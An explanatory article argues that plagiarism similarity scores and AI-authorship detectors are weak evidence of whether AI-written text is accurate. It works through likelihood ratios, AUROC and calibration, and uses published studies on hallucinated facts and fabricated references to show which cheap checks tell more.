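# Why Originality Checks Say Little About Whether AI Output Is Trustworthy, and Which Cheap Checks Say More

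## What it takes for a check to be evidence of accuracy

Large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that write one word or word piece at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to each possible next piece, then picks one and adds it. Most of what these models write is grammatical and well organised, but some of it is false, so anyone who wants to use it has to decide how far to rely on it. Because looking up every claim takes time, readers and institutions often go by what they can see quickly, such as a low plagiarism score, polished prose, a confident tone or a list of references. Researchers have also built quick checks that look for factual errors more directly, for instance by asking the model the same question again. Either kind of check is evidence of accuracy only if its results tend to differ between true and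 false answers, which can be measured.

### Why a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one

A model acquires its probabilities mainly in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labeled true or false, so the model has only examples of fluent language to approximate. Errors in spelling and bracket matching fade as models grow, because both follow patterns. Since birthdays follow no pattern, a model has little or nothing to derive one from if the training text mentions it once or never, but it can complete a sentence with the wrong date just as easily.

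*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument a mathematical form. It compares writing with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The paper proves that a pretrained model's error rate in writing is at least about double its error rate in judging. For arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, the share that the model gets wrong should be at least about the share that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the training text contains no errors. Models seldom get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear many times in the training text.

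That theorem covers pretraining only. Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but most of the tests they use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%, so it ranks below o4-mini on accuracy despite making far fewer errors.

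The resulting falsehoods can be very specific. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, one gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another described an investment fund, and the third gave "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot declined to answer or asked for context.

Researchers use "hallucination" for a plausible statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original. Work on summaries extended it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true, and it later came to mean factual errors as well. The last two senses can conflict. In the paper's example, a model reads a passage that places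 Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that a hallucination, while someone who works on factual questions might not. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to specify a standard of truth first, along with a rule for conflicts between sources. The advice applies to checks as well, because comparing a sentence with a document and comparing it with the world can give opposite verdicts even when both checks work correctly.

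"Trustworthy" here means only factually reliable. A factually reliable text may still be unfair, badly argued or copied from someone else.

A surface check judges a text by its wording, style or layout, without comparing its claims with the world. A plagiarism score is a surface check because the software compares the text's wording with the wording of other texts. Wording and style are the regularities that models learn best in pretraining, which is a reason to doubt surface checks in general. Some surface feature might still correlate with accuracy, but finding out requires counting how often texts with that feature are accurate.

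### The likelihood ratio

For a check that ends in a pass or a fail, the basic quantity is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio of a pass = share of correct answers that pass ÷ share of incorrect answers that pass

If the ratio is 1, the reader learns nothing from a pass. Doctors use the same ratio to interpret diagnostic tests. They convert the probability that a patient has a disease into odds, which are that probability divided by the probability that the patient doesn't have it, and then multiply the odds by the ratio. *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* (Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh, 2019) gives the example of a blood sugar test for diabetes in a population where 10% have the disease. The test is positive in 60% of people with diabetes and 5% of healthy people, so its ratio is 12. A positive result therefore raises a person's odds of having diabetes from 0.11 to 1.33,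 which is a probability of 57%.

Suppose a language model gives 1,000 answers, 800 of them correct, and a check passes 95% of the correct answers and 95% of the incorrect ones. Then 760 correct and 190 incorrect answers pass, so 80% of the passing answers are correct, the same share as before the check. A seller could truthfully say that the check passes 95% of correct answers, but a reader can't tell from that figure whether passing makes an answer more likely to be correct without also knowing what share of incorrect answers pass.

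A more useful check passes 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the incorrect ones. That gives 720 correct and 80 incorrect passes, so 90% of the answers that pass are right. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.40 = 2.25, which raises the odds that a passing answer is right from 4:1 to 9:1. The 200 failures include 80 correct answers, so failing this check halves an answer's chance of being right, from 80% to 40%. With the 95/95 check, 40 of the 50 failures are correct, so failing it leaves that chance at 80%.

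### Discrimination and AUROC

Many checks return a score, such as a confidence between 0 and 100, instead of a verdict. A threshold turns the score into a pass or fail, but the likelihood ratio then depends on the threshold chosen. Discrimination, meaning how well the score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, is a more general property. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that pass against the share of incorrect answers that pass, for every possible threshold.

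The area has a simpler meaning than its name suggests. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as a bet. Draw one correct and one incorrect answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score; AUROC is how often the bet wins. In full, counting a tie as half a win:

AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer

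An AUROC of 0.5 means a score ranks answers no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. The formula also works for the 90/40 check, which has only two scores, pass and fail. Its 800 correct and 200 incorrect answers form 160,000 pairs. The correct answer passes and the incorrect one fails in 86,400 pairs, the two tie in 67,200, and the correct answer fails while the incorrect one passes in the remaining 6,400. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (86,400 + 33,600) ÷ 160,000 = 0.75. For the 95/95 check it is 0.5.

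A value of 0.75 is decent by the standards of the field. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 hallucination detectors on 17 sets of questions and tasks. On one small model, Llama-3.2-3B, two detectors that read the model's internal states averaged 0.75 and 0.57 over all the tasks. A value below 0.5 means that a detector tends to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than incorrect ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found this with three of six detection methods on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, of which leading models have far more).

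### Calibration

Scores meant as probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the share of answers that prove correct. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 70 are right, the gap is 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, averages such gaps. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, drops the sign, and weights each bin by the number of answers in it:

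ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose the same model gives another 300 answers at 60% confidence and gets 180 of them right. That bin has no gap, so the ECE over all 400 answers is a quarter of 20 points, or 5 points. This score looks respectable, but the answers with the highest confidence, which a reader is most likely to act on, are still 20 points off. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) notes that ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because the formula drops the sign of each gap. The result also depends somewhat on how the bins are drawn.

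A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated yet fail to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, or the reverse. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) describes a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is close to zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because identical scores cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Conversely, a model that gave every correct answer 99% and every incorrect answer 98% would have an AUROC of 1 but be badly overconfident about its mistakes.

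Bad calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. With a sample of graded answers, one can rescale the confidence scores so that they match the observed accuracy, but this doesn't change the order of the answers. In Grimbly's experiments, seven models answered multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages, and their confidence was the probability they assigned to the chosen option. AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate on the African-language questions at or below its English one, a model could answer only the 7.6% it was most confident about. Recalibration lowered the calibration error but didn't change that share. Discrimination therefore matters most for sorting good answers from bad, while calibration matters when people take a stated percentage at face value or have to set a threshold.

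### Base rates, costs and kinds of error

The likelihood ratio and AUROC describe a check, but its value also depends on where someone uses it, and above all on how common errors are there. That base rate varies enormously. Across the question sets that Cherif used with small models, the share of hallucinated answers ranged from 2.5% to 93%. Applied to batches with those error rates, and to the batch from the example above, the 90/40 check gives these results:

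| Share of all answers that are wrong | Share of passes that are right | Share of failures that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 99% | 13% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% |
| 93% | 14% | 99% |

The likelihood ratio of a pass is 2.25 in every row. Most alarms are false when errors are rare. When nearly every answer is wrong, a pass roughly doubles the chance that an answer is right, but six in seven answers that pass are still wrong.

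A high AUROC doesn't prevent this problem. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for a detector of the word pieces at which hallucinations begin. These made up only 2.4% of the text, and the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly, the share of alarms that are justified, averaged over thresholds) was 0.33. Random alarms would have scored 0.024, so the detector had found a real signal, but on that average about two in three alarms were false. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) cites earlier work by Saito and Rehmsmeier to explain that measures based on precision, unlike summaries of the ROC curve, depend on how common the target is.

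A check takes computation to run and leaves work for people to do. In tests by Li and colleagues, repeated-answer methods generated five extra responses per question, so they consistently took more computation than methods that reuse the probabilities from a single answer. Li and colleagues also found that detectors with similar AUROC could differ greatly in running time, and that the extra computation helped less on question answering than on reasoning and code.

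Suppose that verifying one answer by hand takes ten minutes. Verifying all 1,000 answers in the example then takes 167 hours, while verifying only the 200 that fail the 90/40 check takes 33 hours and finds 120 of the 200 errors. The other 80 errors are in answers that passed and so aren't verified. Whether the time saved is worth missing them depends on how much harm an undetected error does, and on whether people stay alert to errors in answers that passed. Automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself) makes them less likely to do so.

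Finally, each check can detect only some kinds of error. When OpenAI's researchers asked a chatbot for the birthday of one of their co-authors, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but it would do little to expose a popular misconception that appears so often in the training text that the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Liu and colleagues give the example of a summary in which a company beat expectations, although according to the article it had missed them. Comparing the summary with the article would reveal the error, but checking that the article exists would not. If the article itself were wrong, a faithful summary would pass the comparison and still be false.

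An AUROC figure depends on the mix of errors in the test data, which is one reason to be careful with any single figure. One detector that Li and colleagues tested checks whether repeated answers support or contradict the first. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.81 on mathematical word problems but 0.53 on theorem-based science questions.

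## How a plagiarism score is computed and why it does not register truth

A plagiarism checker compares the wording of a text with a database of other texts. The share that matches is the similarity score and the rest is the originality score, so a text with 5% similarity has 95% originality. The scores are useful for checking AI output because a language model can reproduce passages from its training text or from documents a user has given it. They are a doubtful sign of accuracy, because nothing in this method gives a reason to expect true text to match less than false text.

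### From wording to a percentage

Comparing an essay with billions of pages letter by letter would take too long, so checkers compare small sets of numbers called fingerprints. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing* (2003), describe a widely used way to make fingerprints and tried it in MOSS, a service that finds copied programming homework.

The software first removes irrelevant differences, such as differences in capitalization, spacing and punctuation. It then cuts the text into overlapping sequences of a fixed length, counted in letters or words. With five-word sequences, the first covers words 1 to 5, the second words 2 to 6, and so on. A hash function turns each sequence into a number. Identical sequences always get the same number and different ones almost never do, so the software can find shared wording by looking for matching numbers.

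Storing every number would make the index much larger than the documents, so the software has to discard most of them. Keeping every tenth one would not work, because a single extra character at the start of a copy would shift all the positions and the copy would no longer share fingerprints with the original. Keeping only the numbers divisible by, say, ten solves that problem but can leave long gaps in which the software misses any copying. Winnowing instead looks at w consecutive numbers at a time and keeps the smallest in each such window. Neighboring windows usually share their smallest number, so on random data the method keeps only about 2 in every w + 1. It also comes with a guarantee. Two documents that share a passage of at least

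t = w + k − 1

letters or words will always have a fingerprint in common. A passage of that length contains w consecutive sequences, which means that one whole window is identical in both documents, and so is its smallest number. Passages shorter than k never match, which keeps out coincidences such as a shared "the".

Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues applied a version of this method to 284,834 research papers posted on the online archive arXiv between 1991 and early 2005. They used sequences of seven words and set the guaranteed match length at twelve words. Many matches were stock phrases, such as "this work was supported in part by", which appeared in 12,966 papers. After they screened out common phrases, 17,621 pairs of papers by different authors still overlapped, often because the authors had worked together before. Filtering out such cases left 677 pairs. Of the first 20 they read,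 16 were clear plagiarism. In one of the other four, both papers quoted the same passage by Einstein.

Commercial checkers may differ in detail, but they also look for matching wording in a large collection. Turnitin, whose software many universities use, lists billions of web pages, papers that students have submitted before, and thousands of periodicals and journals. The result is a percentage:

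similarity score = matched words ÷ all words in the text

Turnitin's guide for students prints this fraction with the numerator and denominator swapped. The software doesn't work out what a sentence claims, so it cannot check the claim against the facts.

### What one wrong number does to the score

Suppose an AI model copies this sentence from a medical website: "Healthy adults should not exceed 4,000 milligrams of paracetamol in 24 hours." The advice is accurate, and all eight of the sentence's five-word sequences match the source. If the model instead writes 40,000, ten times the limit, the five sequences that include the dose no longer match. Only 3 of 8 still do, so the sentence with the error is rated more original than the accurate one.

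How far the score falls depends on what the checker counts:

| What the checker counts | Exact copy | Copy with the wrong dose |
|---|---|---|
| Five-word sequences that match | 8 of 8 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Words inside a matching five-word sequence | 12 of 12 (100%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Seven-word sequences that match | 6 of 6 (100%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| Words in matches of more than eight words | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 12 (0%) |

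The third row uses the sequence length that Sorokina and colleagues chose. With their settings, the exact copy is just long enough for a guaranteed match, while the version with the wrong dose can't match at all. The last row reflects an option in iThenticate, a checker that many journals use. According to Scholastica, which makes software for journals, editors can set iThenticate to ignore matches of eight words or fewer. The wrong dose leaves matching runs of only five and six words.

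Commercial tools can still match copied text after some changes. *A Cohesive Distillation Architecture for Neural Language Models* (2023) reports a test of the checker PlagScan on documents that consisted entirely of copied text with small changes of wording. PlagScan matched 63% of the text on average. A tolerant checker would probably still match most of the paracetamol sentence, but that wouldn't expose the error, because a harmless word change would produce much the same score.

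The score also changes in the same way whether the model introduces an error or corrects one. If the website had misprinted the dose as 40,000 and the model had corrected it, the count would again fall from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The checker measures how much the wording differs from that of other texts, and a sentence can differ from its source because it is less accurate, more accurate or a paraphrase.

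The full report can be more useful than the percentage score. In iThenticate, an editor can open the matched source next to the submitted text, and an editor who did this with the paracetamol sentence might notice that the two doses differ. But the editor has to compare the claims, and can do so this way only for passages the software has matched.

### How the score became a pass mark

Companies that sell or distribute these tools make no claim about accuracy, and most of them don't claim to detect plagiarism either. Turnitin says it doesn't check for plagiarism. It finds matching text and leaves the instructor to decide whether a match is a proper quotation, a poor paraphrase or plagiarism, and it names no acceptable score. Crossref, the organization through which many publishers use iThenticate, leaves decisions about originality to its members. In its guide for editors, *Using Crossref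 Similarity Check* (2018), the publisher Springer Nature warns that a low score doesn't rule out plagiarism and a high one doesn't prove it. It advises editors to look at the match with each source before the total. For a document of about 5,000 words, it treats a match of 1–5% with one source as generally harmless and asks for a careful check above 20%.

Meddings (2011), the Crossref manager responsible for the service, wrote in *CrossCheck Plagiarism Screening* that new users commonly asked which score indicates a problem, and that there was no "magic number". A score of 30% could be one long copied passage or many small matches, and editors may accept overlap in a description of methods that they would not accept in the conclusions. But Meddings also recommends using the score to quickly set aside papers with hardly any matches. This saves a lot of time for an editor with hundreds of manuscripts,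 which makes a threshold attractive. A low score then works as a pass in practice, regardless of the official guidance.

Some institutions have written similarity thresholds into their rules. The University Grants Commission's *Promotion of Academic Integrity and Prevention of Plagiarism in Higher Educational Institutions* (2018), a regulation for all Indian universities, defines levels of plagiarism by similarity. Up to 10% carries no penalty. A student whose thesis falls between 10% and 40% has to revise it, one between 40% and 60% may not resubmit for a year, and one above 60% has their registration cancelled. The regulation excludes attributed quotations and reference lists from the count, and a panel must establish misconduct before it imposes a penalty. The University of Hyderabad, which adopted the rule for doctoral theses, permits a similarity index of up to 10%.

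McKenna (2022), in *The moral outrage about plagiarism belies our educative failure*, draws on quality audits of ten universities in four countries. Eight of them required a score below a set percentage before students could submit their work, so students kept rewording the highlighted passages until the score was low enough. Instructors who run writing workshops in South Africa and other African countries describe the same habit in an article for Social Science Space, and say participants always ask what percentage is acceptable.

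McKenna objects that such rules teach students to trick software. They may also harm accuracy somewhat, because someone who rewords a correct passage only to lower a score can introduce an error, as in the paracetamol example, and the checker will record the result as an improvement. Weber-Wulff (2019), in *Plagiarism detectors are a crutch, and a problem*, urged academics and editors to read more carefully instead of relying on the software to catch recycled text.

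### Similarity scores of AI-written papers

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, researchers began running its output through plagiarism checkers, and the scores were often low. For *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (2023), Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 write 30 short medical papers with references. A commercial checker flagged an average of 5% of the text as plagiarized. The researchers then looked up all 115 references and found that 54 (47%) were invented, 53 (46%) were real works cited with wrong details such as the year or volume, and 8 (7%) were correct.

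The study shows that a text can have a very low similarity score and a reference list that is almost entirely wrong. It doesn't show that original text is unreliable, because it has no comparison group of accurate papers and so gives only one half of a likelihood ratio. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also didn't check the statements in the papers themselves, and they note that these may have been more accurate than the references.

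Fabricated references tend to produce a lower similarity score than real ones, unless the user excludes the bibliography from the check. A checker tends to match a correct reference because the same title and authors appear in other papers' reference lists, while an invented title has no such entries to match.

*Comparing scientific abstracts generated by ChatGPT to real abstracts* (Gao, Howard and colleagues, 2023) compared 50 abstracts from leading medical journals with abstracts ChatGPT wrote from the same titles. ChatGPT had no access to the studies, so it made up the results, although its patient numbers were about the right size. On iThenticate, the median similarity score was 100 for the real abstracts and 27 for the generated ones. On a free checker, the medians were 62.5 and 0. Anyone who used originality to pick out the trustworthy abstracts would usually have picked the fabricated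 ones.

Most of that gap probably arose because the real abstracts were already on the internet, so the checkers could match them with themselves. The day before publication, the same abstracts would presumably have scored far lower despite being just as accurate. Gao and colleagues therefore show that text with invented data can score low, but their figures don't show how true and false text compare when both are new.

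To find out whether a text is true, someone has to check its statements. Safrai and Orwig (2024), in *Utilizing artificial intelligence in academic writing*, checked a review article that ChatGPT-4 wrote on fertility preservation, their own specialty. Two plagiarism checkers gave the article scores of 4% and 2%. Of the 27 statements that would normally need a citation, they found four wrong. One called the final cells of a stage of sperm production "secondary spermatocytes" when they are spermatids. Of the 25 references, four were made up and only nine were correct in every detail.

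The two checkers flagged five passages between them. One was the phrase "They have not yet undergone the process of", which also occurs in a paper on marine organisms. None of the five came from the four wrong statements, so all four passed. At most five of the 23 correct statements failed, so the likelihood ratio of a pass, for correct statements relative to wrong ones, is between 0.78 and 1. Four errors are too few for a reliable estimate, but these results do not suggest that statements that passed were more likely to be correct.

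OpenAI has since replaced the models in all of these tests, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes. But the checker still has no way to recognize a wrong dose, whichever model wrote it.

### When more copying goes with fewer errors

The score may be misleading, rather than just uninformative, when a model writes from supplied documents, which is a common situation. A model given good sources can borrow their wording, which raises similarity, but it may also be less likely to make things up.

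Margetts, Karnik and colleagues (2024), in *Use of AI Language Engine ChatGPT 4.0 to Write a Scientific Review*, produced three first drafts of a review article on Alzheimer's disease and bone. A person wrote one, GPT-4 wrote another on its own, and GPT-4 wrote the third from papers that the human authors had selected. The researchers ran the drafts through Turnitin and checked the references that GPT-4 had given:

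| First draft | Similarity | Wrong references |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10% | – |
| GPT-4 alone | 9% | 19 of 43 (44%) |
| GPT-4 with supplied papers | 36% | 6 of 70 (9%) |

The draft with the most wrong references scored best on originality. Under the Indian thresholds, these raw scores would let it pass without penalty, while the draft with supplied papers would have to be withdrawn. Reducing that draft's score to 19% took a good deal of extra editing.

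The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 could cite the supplied papers by document number and so had no authors or years to get wrong. The table also covers only references, on a single topic. *Using GPT-4 to write a scientific review article* (Wang, Bhandary and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable gap in similarity scores on another subject, sex differences in cancer. Text that GPT-4 wrote from supplied papers scored 34% on iThenticate, against 10% for text it wrote without them. The higher score came largely from a couple of nearly verbatim passages. The two versions were about equally close in meaning to a human-written review. The result confirms that supplying sources raises similarity, but it doesn't show whether doing so made the text more accurate.

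Turnitin gives students a related warning: a score of zero may mean that an essay contains no evidence from sources at all.

Research on automatic summaries has studied the link between copying and errors more closely. A summary is faithful if it says nothing that its source document doesn't support. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, had people rate the faithfulness of sentences from several summarization models, each trained on news articles from either CNN and the Daily Mail or the BBC. The model summaries stayed close to the articles' wording in the CNN and Daily Mail collection but reworded almost everything in the BBC collection. The share of three-word sequences that didn't occur in the article was 39% for CNN and the Daily Mail and 98% for the BBC. The best model, BERTSUM, had a faithfulness score of 95% on the CNN and Daily Mail articles and 61% on the BBC articles. An older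 model scored 70% and 40%.

The two collections differ in more than the amount of copying, since each BBC summary condenses a whole article into one sentence. Within the first collection, more copying didn't always mean more faithfulness, and the quality of the model can matter more. BERTSUM reworded nearly three times as much as the older model but was far more faithful (95% against 70%).

This complicates the search for better methods, because a developer can make summaries more faithful just by having the model copy more. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) plotted how faithful summaries were at each level of rewording, as a control. Several previously proposed improvements did not consistently beat this control at the same level of rewording. The researchers then trained a program to choose among candidate summaries, and on two collections its choices were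 both more faithful and more reworded than the baseline's, so copying is not the only way to avoid unsupported statements.

Later work found a similar pattern in systems that look up documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, found that answers that copied more from the documents contained fewer unfaithful statements. They wrote three kinds of prompts that make a model quote more, found that the resulting answers were more faithful, and used such answers to train a model to copy by default. They believe that copying makes the model rely on the documents over what it learned in training. Part of the effect may have a simpler explanation, since a sentence copied word for word can hardly contradict the passage it came from.

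*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) cites a 2023 audit of systems that answer questions with citations. The audit found that answers closer to the wording of the web pages they cited tended to have more accurate citations, but people found them less useful.

A high similarity score still doesn't guarantee quality. The checker may not have the source that the text is supposed to be faithful to. A summary of a company's internal report could copy half the report's sentences and still score 0%. The source may also be wrong. If the medical website had said 40,000 milligrams, an exact copy would match 8 of 8 sequences and could kill someone.

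Copying can also distort an accurate source. If an article says "No trial has shown that the drug prevents migraine in most adults" and a model copies only the last seven words, all three five-word sequences in the copy match the article, but the copy states as fact what the article says no trial has shown. Durmus and colleagues left out of their ratings any sentence that was an exact copy or an unbroken piece of a source sentence, because such sentences are very likely to be faithful. That is reasonable for news summaries, but it means they assumed that the most heavily copied sentences were reliable without measuring it. They do give an example of copied pieces joined wrongly. An article reported the death of the world's oldest person, born on March 5, 1898, and a model's summary, using only words from the article, said that she had died on that date.

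In the same study, Durmus and colleagues compared several automatic measures, including word overlap, with the human ratings. On the heavily reworded BBC summaries, only their own method, which compares answers to questions about the summary and the article, still correlated with human judgments of faithfulness. Word overlap was of little help there even though it was measured against the right source, which a plagiarism checker often doesn't have.

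### What a low score does establish

A low similarity score shows that the software found little of the text's wording in its database. This helps a publisher who worries about copied passages, but it doesn't rule out plagiarism. *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection* (Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 systems in eight languages and concluded that they miss some plagiarism and sometimes flag text that isn't plagiarized. According to Springer Nature's guide, iThenticate cannot compare figures and tables, match a text with its source in another language, or find paraphrases.

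Language models have made paraphrasing easy. For *Can AI Tools Reliably and Effectively Detect Plagiarism in Scientific Writing?*, Murdock and Tadinada (2025) assembled papers entirely from paragraphs that others had published. A free checker flagged every paragraph, but only 3 of 90 after ChatGPT or Google's Bard had reworded the papers. The tests date from 2023 and involved one free tool, so the exact figure shouldn't be applied to commercial products, but the weakness follows from the method, because a checker has no fingerprint to find when no run of words survives.

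Copied ideas are harder still to detect. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier work that used the same methods as 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a one-to-one copy of an existing method), and the researchers checked scores of 4 and 5 with the earlier work's authors. They confirmed such scores for 12 documents (24%). The share rises to 36% if it includes cases where they could not reach those authors. One proposal matched a published paper step by step but called the paper's weighted adjacency matrix a "resonance graph".

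The experts were told to presume plagiarism, so they may have overestimated it. In four cases, the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. The confirmed figure already includes those corrections. The sample is also small, and most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

Gupta and Pruthi then ran the confirmed cases through Turnitin, along with 36 proposals they had deliberately made by having a model reword published papers. Turnitin did not identify the original paper for any of them. When they gave GPT-4o a reworded proposal together with its source, it recognized the copying 89% of the time. With a search engine for research papers and no hint about the source, it did so 68.5% of the time. Most of the difficulty thus lies in finding the right paper, and searching for matching words works poorly when someone has replaced the words.

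A borrowed method may work well, and it has the advantage that someone has already tried it. A proposal that borrows one is false in suggesting that the idea is new. That is a factual claim about earlier research, and a low similarity score did not show whether it was true, even though the claim was about originality.

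## What AI-authorship detectors measure

A text that matches nothing in a plagiarism database may still come from a language model, so many institutions also run authorship detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote it. The best detectors now make few mistakes on text written entirely by a person or entirely by AI. This does not show that their results also indicate whether a text is accurate.

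### Predictability scores and trained classifiers

One design relies on the way language models write. A model mostly picks words to which it assigns a high probability, so its text tends to be predictable to other models too. The detector runs the text through a language model, notes the probability of each word that actually comes next, and combines these into a score. A common one is perplexity:

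perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first word and n is the number of words. Four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.25 have a perplexity of 2.2, roughly the same as if there were two equally likely words at each step. Replacing the last word with one that has a probability of 0.01 raises the perplexity to 5. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors also measure how much predictability varies through the text, and others, such as Binoculars, compare the probabilities from two models.

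An improbable word raises perplexity whether it is a mistake, a rare surname or a correct but surprising result. The wrong dose in the paracetamol example would probably make the sentence look slightly more human to a detector.

The other design is a classifier. Developers collect texts by people and texts by models, label each text by its source, and train a program to tell the two groups apart. The program finds its own distinguishing features, but it isn't trained to tell true statements from false ones, because the labels record only who wrote each text.

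Detectors usually output a percentage or a category. The machine learning conference NeurIPS used the commercial classifier Pangram on submissions. According to NeurIPS (2026), Pangram splits a document into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each contains AI text, and flags those above 0.75. The score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a document can score 100% even if AI didn't write every word. GPTZero, a competitor, sorts documents into "AI", "human" and "mixed".

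### How often detectors flag human writing

A false positive is a human text that a detector flags as AI. Researchers count false positives using texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Epoch AI, a research group, collected 495 such passages by 99 established writers and tested the detector versions available in June 2026. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. Each of the three missed at most 2 of 297 passages that recent models had written from a short prompt. Even if a detector flags none of the 495 human passages, its actual false positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, which matters to a university that screens tens of thousands of essays.

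The false-positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analyzed applications to an American master's program that asks for five essays. In 2020 and 2021, GPTZero confidently labeled only 0.1% of essays as AI-written, but 0.5–0.7% of applicants had at least one such essay. An institution that forbids any AI help would also have to act on "mixed" verdicts. With those included, Pangram wrongly flagged about 1.5% of essays and 6–7% of applicants.

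Free detectors can be far worse. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 of them on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written between 2018 and 2022. False-positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one simple predictability score. They then retested the manuscripts after professional editors had revised them under rules that barred AI rewriting. The false-positive rate fell from 17% to 8% for MAGE, a classifier, but rose from 20% to 27% for LastDE+, which uses predictability. Neither the author nor the content had changed, so the detectors must have been responding to style.

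Text that a person wrote and an AI then polished has no obvious correct label, and results for it vary widely. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, a 2026 test of five detectors, Pangram classified 75% of such peer reviews as human and GPTZero only 10.5%. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) found that Pangram flagged 43% of human texts after an older model had made extremely minor edits. But when NeurIPS had a newer model copyedit ten excerpts, Pangram flagged none.

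### Who wrote it and whether it is true

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether a detector that works from style can also recognize false statements. They retrained Grover, a classifier for machine-written news, on labeled examples for each task, which gave it a chance to learn how false statements differ from true ones.

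In one task, a language model answered questions about CNN articles. The researchers discarded nonsensical answers and labeled the rest true or false, and the detector had to distinguish the true answers from the false ones. In another, they reversed some statements in New York Times articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting it in others. This kept the number of negations constant and the style almost unchanged. For comparison, they had the detector separate human from machine text.

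| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and machine-written ones | 94% |
| Human articles with and without one machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Human and machine answers to questions | 83% |
| True and false machine answers | 71% |
| Original articles and ones with ten changed negations | 65% |
| Original articles and ones with two changed negations | 53% |

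The detector could spot a single machine-written sentence at the end of a long article, but it did little better than chance when two statements had been altered. A pass on that test has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. Its 71% accuracy on true and false answers is better, but some of that came from answer length. A single false statement made an answer count as false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a program that used only length reached 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

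Two volunteers tried the question-answering task on about 100 examples. The one who had only the text scored 0.68 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The detector scored 0.71. The volunteer who could look things up scored 0.84. With one person in each condition, this is weak evidence, but the gap between the volunteers is large.

Schuster and colleagues explain the result by noting that a language model writes true and false statements in much the same style, because it isn't trying to deceive anyone. People's language tends to change when they lie, and earlier research had used this to detect deception. In the question-answering task, the honest and dishonest users had the same model and differed only in which of its answers they kept.

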